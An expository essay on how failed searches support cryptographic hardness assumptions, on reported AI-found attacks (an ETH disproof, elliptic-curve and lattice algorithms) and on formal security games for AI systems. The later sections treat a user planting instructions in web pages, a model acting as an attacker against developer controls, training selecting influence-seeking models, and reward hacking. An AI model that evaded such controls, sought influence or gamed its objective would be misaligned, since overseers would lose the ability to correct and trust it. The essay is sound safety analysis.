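How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a cryptographer starts with a 10 per cent belief that a practical attack exists, and thinks that decades of research would have found it 80 per cent of the time. After the research fails, Bayes' rule gives

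0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

If the research would have found the attack only 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because everyone used similar methods, the result is about 7.2 per cent. SIKE, a key-exchange scheme meant to resist quantum computers, is a real example. Researchers had studied its basic idea for eleven years without breaking it when, in 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack that broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem about curves published in 1997.

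When an AI system solves a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, it shows that people's failure to find an attack was weaker evidence of security than they thought. A cryptographer may then have to raise the probability that an attack exists from 2.2 towards 7.2 per cent. But a failed AI search for an attack is new evidence for the assumption. If the AI system would find half of the attacks that people missed, its failure lowers the probability from 7.2 to about 3.7 per cent. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, welcomes AI mathematics as a way to find out where confidence is justified.

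Newer assumptions are at greater risk because people have studied them less. HAWK, a signature scheme, had passed two rounds of a NIST competition for schemes that resist quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that no earlier attack had exploited, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme. The weakness was in the particular lattice its designers had chosen, and the attack did not break the general lattice problem behind it.

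A failed search for an attack counts as evidence for a hardness assumption only if people hear about it. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) links to a news report that OpenAI has told its researchers to stay away from mathematics that could break cryptography. Schneier expects the restriction to help for a few months, until open models catch up. Meanwhile, the company's silence will be weaker evidence that an assumption is safe.

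### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Cook describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, which is faster but still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps. From ETH, researchers derived hundreds of results about how slow algorithms for other problems must be.

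The hypothesis is false. An OpenAI model found a disproof on 16 October 2026 and finished a version in the proof language Lean the next day, as Zhang Jing (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports. OpenAI published it on 26 October. Less than six hours later Anthropic published a separate disproof by its model Claude, also with a Lean proof. Both companies' algorithms count the solutions in time

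2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly: with natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million variables, 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.07 for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It is also multiplied by a constant that the O notation omits.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. It has three variables and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both rules. Because the rules share variable 2, this count can't be found by counting the solutions to each rule separately and multiplying. The method replaces variable 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times variable 2 plus T times variable 3. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules no longer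 share a variable, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The value and slope of the line at T = 1 give its value at T = 0, which is the answer to the original problem. For large problems, the method must construct blends that separate the variables into many small groups, and most of the proof is about limiting the computation this requires.

None of this speeds up any real computation. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note Szeider posted the day after the announcement, uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to show how large an input must be before its algorithms stop being an exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text needs 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The faster algorithm in an appendix is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (rules), a number with 39,457 digits, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Szeider also checked that the Lean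 theorem states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

Dias and Lima found that, for problems with a bounded number of rules per variable, the running time OpenAI proved drops below 2ⁿ only when the number of variables and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Anthropic's method does better, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that it gains nothing for general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

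OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts raw research data. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading a group to examine and explain the disproof. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary disproof.

### Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves

ETH is a worst-case hypothesis, and deployed encryption does not depend on it. But within days researchers had applied the new counting methods to a problem that does matter. P-256 and similar standards use groups whose elements are points on an elliptic curve, and they are secure only if discrete logarithms in those groups are hard. For a curve over a b-bit prime field, the best general attack had taken about 2^(b/2) steps. At the end of October Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others in Bochum posted an algorithm with expected time

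2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))),

as reported by kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Kaarelson reached a subexponential time with Anthropic's counting method. On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren posted an algorithm that makes no random choices, on the assumption that OpenAI's construction works as their proof requires.

The preprint contains no estimate of the work needed to break P-256. As an illustration, if the constant hidden in the Bochum formula were 1, the formula would give about 2¹⁶⁷ steps at b = 256, more than the 2¹²⁸ of the old attack. It would drop below 2^(b/2) only for keys of about nine million bits. Satoru Kanno worked through the algorithm of Liu and colleagues for P-256 and found that one part of it, an exhaustive search through combinations, takes far more work than the entire old attack. Kanno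 concludes that the paper gives no reason to lower the estimate of 128 bits of security for P-256, but adds that neither the paper nor Kanno's check assessed whether other ways of counting would be faster. Liu and colleagues also write that all their theorems have been verified in Lean, but Kanno found no public proof that covers them all.

These algorithms do not refute the assumption in its usual form, "no PPT algorithm computes discrete logarithms on these curves." It may still be true, because a subexponential running time can be larger than every polynomial. But the key length users need depends on the attack's actual running time.

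For decades, the best known algorithms for factoring, the problem RSA relies on, have been subexponential, and nobody has found a polynomial-time one for ordinary computers. By NIST's estimates, an RSA key needs 3,072 bits to match a 128-bit cipher key and 15,360 bits to match a 256-bit one. Elliptic-curve keys have needed only 256 and 512 bits, because the best known attack on them was fully exponential. A subexponential attack that worked at practical sizes could remove this advantage, even though every theorem about PPT attackers would remain true.

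### Structured lattices

Because quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic curves, NIST published replacements in 2024. ML-KEM exchanges keys and ML-DSA signs messages. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic symmetries make the schemes more efficient. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic sent several cryptographers a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For a lattice built from a fixed number k of components, each of size n, it runs in time

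n^(O(log n)).

This running time is called quasi-polynomial. It exceeds every polynomial, so "no polynomial-time attack" can again remain true, but it is far below the elliptic-curve algorithm's 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))). Some proofs need the stronger assumption that every attack takes at least 2^(nᵟ) steps for some δ > 0, and an attack this fast refutes that assumption for these lattices and quantum attackers.

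The current algorithm does not threaten the deployed standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security by adding components, and the exponent in the running time of Anthropic's algorithm grows with the number of components. According to a statement by a group of cryptographers, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even on the smallest standard sizes. Older attacks need vastly fewer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry is more likely to harm them than waiting is.

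Anthropic also reported that it found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent, because nobody can estimate how likely a search was to succeed without knowing the effort behind it. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to refute two assumptions.

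### The NSA advisory

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA said in its press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, it and two other US agencies added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the faster move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article in The Register reporting that British officials confirmed the existence of an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat.

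As of 5 December, nobody has published the discovery, the schemes it affects or the resources an attack would need. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption.

Everything more specific is inference or rumour. In the advisory, the NSA asks operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already named P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the NSA would have given the same list without any new attack. Bellovin takes the NSA's continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems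 have made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

Schneier reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256 "was broken", without details. Cryptographers call a scheme broken if it turns out weaker than expected, even if no one can attack it in practice, so an attack on P-256 that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break. The Bochum preprint may be connected with the advisory, as kjfriedo suggests, but no official source has said so.

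The NSA has reason to hurry even if the attack is impractical today, because someone can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a better algorithm appears. Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. For those secrets, the hardness assumption has to hold against any attack that people and AI systems discover in that time. Signatures only have to resist forgery while others still accept the old key.

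### When an assumption falls

A reduction shows that breaking a scheme would solve a hard problem. This theorem stays true if someone solves the problem, and because the converse usually doesn't hold, the solution need not break the scheme. The original proof for HMAC, a standard way of authenticating messages with a hash function and a secret key, assumed that collisions are hard to find. Wang refuted this assumption for the hash function MD5 by finding collisions, but nobody could use them to forge messages under HMAC. In 2006 Bellare gave a new proof that doesn't assume collisions are hard to find.

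If an assumption proves weaker than expected but doesn't fail completely, users can put the new numbers into the old proof. Suppose a tight reduction had shown that breaking a scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a new algorithm solves the underlying problem in 2¹⁰⁰. The same reduction now guarantees about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the designer can choose a larger key to restore the original security level.

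Researchers who had relied on ETH did something similar. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not refute. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. Most of the old reductions still work with it. One of them turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a flat network with about s² points. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.4) steps on L points would solve 3-SAT in about 2^((s²)^0.4) = 2^(s^0.8) steps, which the 1990 hypothesis rules out. For this problem, ETH ruled out every running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √L, while the 1990 hypothesis rules out only 2^(L^(0.5−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The paper also lists even weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails.

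A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also gives a faster algorithm for any problem that reduces to 3-SAT efficiently enough. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that subexponential algorithms now follow for a large class of problems, including finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. If the chosen points must also be connected to one another, the paper reports that no suitable reduction to 3-SAT and no subexponential algorithm is known. A natural way of writing that condition as a 3-SAT problem uses about n log n variables, which cancels the gain.

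## Writing a security game for an AI system

When a hardness assumption is broken, cryptographers can often base the proof on another one, because the security game stays the same. AI developers have no agreed security game. To write one, they first have to decide what counts as the attacker. It could be a person using the system, the model itself, or the training process that selects the model.

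### Three possible attackers

A user most resembles the attackers that cryptographers study. Users can write prompts, plant instructions in web pages that the model will read, or add false documents to its training data. The developer, who trains and runs the model, is the honest party. A guarantee would mean that no efficient user can make the model give an unacceptable response.

If the model is the attacker, the honest side is the developer's controls, meaning the people and programs that check the model's work and the limits on what it can access. The model wins if it does serious harm despite the controls. A guarantee would cover every model that runs within a given computing budget, so the developer could rely on it without knowing the model's goals, even if training had gone badly wrong.

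The training process searches through possible models for one that scores well on the training objective. It wins if it returns a model that scores well and later does serious harm, which doesn't require any intent. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues for taking this possibility seriously because a search over models that understand the world well may come across some that seek influence. These would also score well, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. The argument leaves open how often this happens. If one candidate in 10,000 scores well and is harmless, and one in a million scores well and seeks influence, a search that returns a random high scorer picks an influence-seeker about once in 101 runs. A longer search doesn't improve the odds, because the score doesn't distinguish the two kinds. A guarantee would mean that every high-scoring model the search can reach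 is safe to use.

A guarantee against one of these attackers doesn't cover the others. For example, a model that no user can trick may still pursue harmful goals, and good goals don't ensure that a model will ignore an instruction planted in an email.

### A game with an outside attacker

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game for the first case. It describes a chatbot, classifier or agent by two algorithms. LEARN turns data into a model, possibly over several rounds of training. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The context is everything else the model receives, such as the developer's instructions or the text of a web page. A true-or-false predicate φ determines whether a combination of prompt, context and result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless.

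The first definition describes how well the system works when nobody interferes with it. The system is p-complete if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) algorithm that chooses a prompt and context without seeing the model, the result satisfies φ with probability at least p.

For the security game, the designer sets flags that list the attacker's powers. The game then runs as follows:

1. The challenger collects data and trains the model round by round. If the flags allow it, the attacker sees the model between rounds and replaces some of the data.
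2. The attacker inspects the finished model or sends it queries, depending on the flags.
3. The attacker submits a prompt and, if allowed, a context.
4. The challenger runs the model on them.
5. The attacker wins if the result violates φ, unless the win was trivial.

A second predicate, ψ, identifies trivial wins, which are discarded. For example, an attacker who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants fly and then ask whether they do. Encryption games also discard wins that no scheme could prevent. The requirement that decryption be correct helps determine which wins to discard in those games, but for an AI system, someone has to judge how much false data a good model should withstand.

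The attacker's advantage is

Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is ε-secure for a given set of powers if no PPT attacker with those powers has an advantage above ε.

Suppose p = 0.99, so that up to 1 per cent of results may be unacceptable without an attack. An attacker that gets an unacceptable result 5 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.04. If the system is 0.02-secure, no attacker succeeds more than 3 per cent of the time. ε means little without p, because a system that fails half the time, whether or not anyone attacks it, has p = 0.5 and is 0-secure. The sum (1 − p) + ε matters to users because it limits how often the system fails under attack.

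Even p = 0.99 is demanding, because it has to hold for every efficient algorithm that chooses prompts. One such algorithm multiplies two large random primes and asks the model for the factors. Unless φ accepts "I don't know" as an answer, the model will almost always fail, and p will be close to 0.

Another problem is that the challenger in this game trains the model after the attacker's program is fixed, so the randomness of training acts as a secret key. Real users instead attack a particular model that a company has already released. If any prompt reliably makes that model misbehave, then there is a short program that prints the prompt and wins, even if nobody knows how to write that program. Rogaway described the same problem for SHA-256, which is also a single fixed function.

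### Combining a proposer with a judge

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about systems with two parts, a proposer that produces a result and a judge that looks at the prompt and the result and accepts or rejects the result. If the judge rejects it, the user gets an empty answer. The proposer might be responsible for helpfulness and the judge for harmlessness, with φ requiring both.

If the judge is p₁-complete and the proposer p₂-complete, the combined system satisfies

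p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1,

because it fails only if at least one part fails. Two parts with p = 0.99 give at least 0.98. For security, the proof turns an attacker on the whole system into an attacker on each part, by simulating the other part. Under attack, the combined system then fails with probability at most

(1 − p₁ + ε₁) + (1 − p₂ + ε₂).

If both parts are 0.99-complete and 0.01-secure, this is 4 per cent. The simulation may have to train the other part from scratch. A PPT attacker can do that, but a bound in actual computing time would have to cover attackers that have enough compute to train a model.

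The theorem holds only if an empty answer counts as acceptable. Suppose that the proposer always gives helpful but harmful results and the judge always rejects them. Both do their jobs perfectly, so p₁ = p₂ = 1, and the formula gives p = 1. But the user never receives anything, so if φ requires a helpful answer, the combined system fails every time.

Villa and colleagues use "security" to mean protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself". But the judge's half of the bound also applies when the proposer is hostile, since it covers any efficient method of producing results that might fool the judge. With the numbers above, a harmful result gets past the judge at most 2 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts raise the risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87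 per cent.

This reduction shows that the whole is secure if its parts are. It does not end in a hard problem, so someone still has to find an assumption that implies the parts are secure.

### Nobody can compute φ

In an encryption or signature game, the challenger can check for a win with a simple computation. Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", because no program can decide in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless. If one could, the developer would run it on every result and block the bad ones. (Cryptographers have proved limits on filters that have to work without such a program.)

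The theorem about proposers and judges still holds despite this difficulty, because its proof passes the attacker's prompts from one system to another and never has to evaluate φ. But nobody can run the game mechanically to find p and ε. Developers can ask people to judge a sample of results. If they find 100 unacceptable results among 10,000, then p is about 0.99 for that way of choosing prompts, but the definition requires p to hold for every efficient way of choosing them.

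Another option is to replace φ with something a computer can evaluate. *MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, with a reward function that scores the defender's responses. It proves that once training reaches an equilibrium, every response the defender might give to any prompt is safe. An earlier theorem by Liu and others covered only the average score, which can be positive even when one response is disastrous. If 99 responses score +1 and one scores −50, the average is +0.49. In both theorems "safe" means safe according to the reward function, so a harmful response counts as safe if the function scores it wrongly. The guarantee also holds only at equilibrium, so developers need to know that training has reached one. There is less hope of a guarantee without continued training, since NIST has announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is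 robust against all adaptive prompts.

Privacy researchers have a game whose winner a program can identify. The attacker prepares n − 1 training items and two candidates for the last one. The challenger tosses a coin to choose a candidate, trains the model on the n items, and shows the model to the attacker, who has to say which candidate the challenger chose. Villa and colleagues prove that very strong security in this game makes a model useless.

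Consider a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs, and suppose that no attacker guesses correctly with probability above ½ + ε. Swapping the label on one training image then changes the probability of any given answer by at most 2ε. Swapping all n labels, one at a time, changes it by at most 2nε. After all the swaps, the classifier should call cats dogs, and it should do so as reliably as it called them cats before. If it is right with probability p, then

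p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε, so p ≤ ½ + nε.

With 1,000 images and ε = 0.0001, the classifier is right at most 60 per cent of the time. An accurate classifier therefore can't have a negligible ε, but the bound doesn't rule out weaker privacy. At ε = 1/(2n), it allows a perfect classifier.

### Who is asking, and who decides

Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who receives it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as someone who feared such treatment and wanted to recognise it, the model listed the tactics. An honest user and a dishonest one can send the same prompt, and φ must then give both cases the same verdict unless the context distinguishes them.

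Mattsson and colleagues study this using a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players can read advice from a more capable AI. The researchers prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out its best strategy, it always lets the attacker do so too. The theorem excludes games with certain ties and assumes that the attacker can compute whatever the defender can and can also solve systems of linear equations.

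The proof shows how the attacker uses the advice. Suppose the defender has two options and the attacker has two possible attacks. The first option is worth 3 to the defender against the first attack and 1 against the second, while the second option is worth 0 and 2. The adviser recommends using each option half the time. The attacker's best strategy must make both options equally good for the defender, because otherwise the defender would not mix them. If the attacker uses the first attack with probability q, then 1 + 2q = 2 − 2q, so q = ¼. Nobody needs advice to solve a game this small, but in a large game the hard part is finding out which options matter, and the attacker can read those from the defender's strategy.

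The adviser can sometimes avoid the problem by withholding information. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, there are four equally likely situations, and knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. Always revealing the situation leaves the defender's chance of winning at ½, but revealing it only when it favors the defender raises that chance to ¾. The developer can also screen users, or encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harm have precise definitions there. Most conversations with an AI system are not zero-sum, and the researchers say both are harder to define outside zero-sum games.

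Even if everyone could define harm, they would still have to agree on one definition. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication it can take to reach agreement. In the paper's model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. Each objective scores each of D possible states of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree if, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by at most a tolerance ε.

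Nayebi proves that in some cases every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable.

The formula alone does not establish this. Up to a constant factor, it gives about 27 million bits, or a little over three megabytes, for a million objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 0.01. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives, M, grows with the number of states, D, because 30 yes-or-no facts describe about a billion states. For one natural class of protocols, Nayebi proves a stronger bound that is also proportional to D when the agents' initial beliefs are a fixed distance apart.

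Rare states are a bigger problem for agents that have limited computing power and learn by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to detect the difference. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν shrinks like e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states. With only 100 states, the agents would need about e¹⁰⁰ samples, or more than 10⁴³. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective, is inevitable when there are many states. That inference goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that sampling can miss rare states. A system exploits a flaw in a rare state only if its own search finds it.

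Nayebi recommends testing the most dangerous states instead of trying to cover all of them, and choosing a small set of objectives that nearly everyone can accept. The main candidate is corrigibility, meaning the system lets people correct it and switch it off. Nayebi's follow-up work proposes five objectives for corrigibility in strict order of priority, with the assigned task last. A narrower target also makes a security game easier to write, because an engineer can check whether a system left its off switch working much more easily than whether its advice was harmless. But a corrigible system can still do harm if the people in control ask it to.

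### Other differences from cryptography

Someone overseeing an advanced model may be less capable than the model. The honest parties in encryption can also be much weaker than their attacker. They can use a laptop and stay secure against an attacker that performs 2⁸⁰ steps, because they hold a secret key and only have to run a fixed program. The overseer, however, has to judge work that may be too difficult to understand, and has no known equivalent of a secret key to make this easy.

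A security game for an AI system also lacks an equivalent of key length, which a designer can increase to make attacks require far more computation while adding little work for the honest parties. Villa and colleagues limit the attacker to polynomial time but do not say which security parameter the polynomial depends on. Model size is a poor choice because, although a larger model may resist bad prompts better, increasing its size strengthens the attacker when the model itself is the attacker.

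Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, illustrated the gap between cryptography and machine learning with figures from David Evans on how often attacks succeed. Cryptographers aim for a success probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a scheme broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. The corresponding figures were 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰ for computer systems, and ½ and 1 for machine learning. Carlini and colleagues had tested 13 published defences against slightly altered images that fool a classifier, and broken all of them. Carlini concluded that the field resembled cryptography before Shannon.

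High failure rates matter more if one failure can do irreversible harm. At p = 0.99, a system that answers a million ordinary requests may give 10,000 unacceptable results, though most might be minor mistakes. But if a developer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses, the probability of one per use has to be around 10⁻¹¹. Showing this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 billion trials without a catastrophe, and the result would still only cover the kinds of input tested. Cryptographers can claim much smaller probabilities because they derive them from an assumption instead of from tests.

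### What developers can do to the opponent

When the model is the attacker, developers have powers over it that cryptographers lack over real attackers. They can read its program, run it millions of times on inputs they choose, and return it to an earlier state. They can also question copies of it that can't communicate with each other. Cryptographers do some of this to hypothetical attackers in security proofs, as when the solver rewinds a prover to extract its secret. Developers can do it to the actual model, and can retrain or discard the model if they don't like the result.

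Developers can also choose their controls after seeing the model. Cipher designers can't rely on fitting a cipher to one known attacker, because others would come along later. A developer who decides which model runs may need protection only from that model, so a guarantee against it could be enough. The guarantee would have to be renewed whenever the model changed.

These powers have limits. The program consists largely of billions of numbers that people can only partly interpret, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can recognise tests. Developers also can't inspect or rewind users, and if they publish the model, users gain the same access to it as the developers have.

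### Does the adversarial view fit?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether they should think like cryptographers. The case for doing so, sometimes called the "AI safety mindset", is that people who write objectives for a capable optimizer are in the same position as cipher designers. Their objective has to withstand a search for anything that scores well, whereas a bridge only has to withstand ordinary loads.

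Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, suggested that a drive to compress sensory data better would lead an AI system to do science and create art. Critics found that the system could score much higher by producing a long stream of encrypted zeros, which looks impossible to compress, and then revealing the key, which lets the whole stream compress to almost nothing. Advocates of the safety mindset want designers to search for such strategies themselves, invite outsiders to look for more, and treat even harmless odd failures as signs of a faulty design. They want the system to have no harmful goals in the first place, so that nobody has to fight a superhuman opponent, and they regard containment as a backup.

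Opponents of this view accept that it applies to users, because users adapt. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks, users switch to the attacks it misses, and soon it stops almost none. They argue that training is different because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to improve its score, does not look for ways around the developer's safeguards. A method that produces a well-behaved model 99 per cent of the time would therefore keep doing so, and ten independent training runs would all go well with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

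The other side replies that gradient descent can exploit a flawed objective without intent, and that the model it produces may be able to plan. Developers must choose the objective and the data before they know whether that model will be an opponent.

The critics also think it is too much to ask a system to resist every input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. The critics care about whether a system steers towards or away from situations that would make it act badly. The game of Villa and colleagues cannot measure this, because the attacker chooses the prompt.

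A further objection is that deep learning lacks the theory such proofs would need. Classical learning theory wrongly suggested that very large networks would memorise their training data and do badly on new data. Trained networks also often still work after surprising changes to their parts, while rearranging the steps of a cipher usually ruins it. Critics therefore distrust intuitions borrowed from computer security, but the same record gives little reason to trust optimistic intuitions about what training will produce.

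Much of this dispute is about which searches a guarantee has to cover. A guarantee for every search within a given budget would need no theory of gradient descent. But one of those searches looks specifically for harmful models with high scores, so the guarantee fails if that search can find one within the budget. A guarantee for gradient descent alone could still hold, but proving it would require knowing which high-scoring models gradient descent selects, and no existing theory predicts that.

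## Learning and decision rules with guarantees over a whole class of opponents

Theorems outside cryptography already give guarantees against a whole class of opponents without listing the opponents' strategies. Logical induction does this for beliefs about mathematics, outcome indistinguishability for predictions about individuals, and quantilization for actions chosen under a flawed objective.

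### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Every true statement implies this, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner that hasn't computed the digit needs another rule. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes one based on a market.

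Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it must buy or sell the share. A slow process publishes theorems, for instance on day n all those with proofs of at most n characters. The opponents are traders, algorithms that place orders each day in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth over time has a lower limit but no upper limit, where its shares are valued under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far don't rule out. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

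Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader is never down by more than $50. After that it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

To protect the market against one known trader, an algorithm looks for prices at which that trader can't profit. Suppose the trader orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. The algorithm sets the price at 70 cents, where the trader orders nothing. If a trader would still buy at $1, the algorithm sets the price at $1, and the trader can't profit because a share is never worth more than that. Suitable prices always exist if orders change continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" by buying its shares when the price is below 50 cents and selling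 them when it isn't. The algorithm searches exhaustively for prices close enough to suitable ones that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so less than $1 in total.

To cover all traders at once, the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, so every efficient trader appears in the list. It then combines them into one "trading firm", adding one more trader each day. The firm runs trader k with every whole-dollar budget b and multiplies its trades by 2^(−k−b). These weights keep the firm's total losses below $2, so if any trader could make unlimited gains, the firm would too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the firm gains less than $1, which means no efficient trader can exploit the market.

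Logical inductors learn any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take years to check. The price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could buy cheap shares and wait for them to pay out. The price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents if the digits are hard to predict. The existence of logical inductors requires no such hardness assumption.

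The guarantee holds only in the limit and can be weak before then. The firm gains less than $1 in total and loses less than $2 on its other traders, so trader k with budget b, which has weight 2^-(k+b), gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 40th trader with a $10 budget, that bound is about $3.4 quadrillion.

No program can compute how long the market takes to become accurate. Suppose one could name, for every statement and margin of error, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. Someone could then search for a proof of a statement while also watching for a price too low for a theorem. One search would eventually succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. This would decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do.

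Cryptographers can often replace a claim about polynomial time with one about a definite number of steps. Here, a stricter limit on traders, such as n² steps, would only make the market less capable and reduce the computation needed to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Predictions that no test in a class can refute

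It is hard to say what makes a prediction such as "a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years" correct, because each patient either survives or doesn't. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether a test can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predicted probabilities. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

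|Pr[A(patient, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(patient, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are over 60, and 40 per cent of them survive, compared with 80 per cent of the younger patients. A predictor that gives everyone 0.6 is right on average. A test that outputs 1 if the patient is over 60 and survived will do so with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on real data and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on simulated data. This advantage of 0.1 shows that lowering the predictions for patients over 60 would improve the predictor. Reducing them to 0.4 halves the mean squared distance from the true probabilities, from 0.04 to 0.02.

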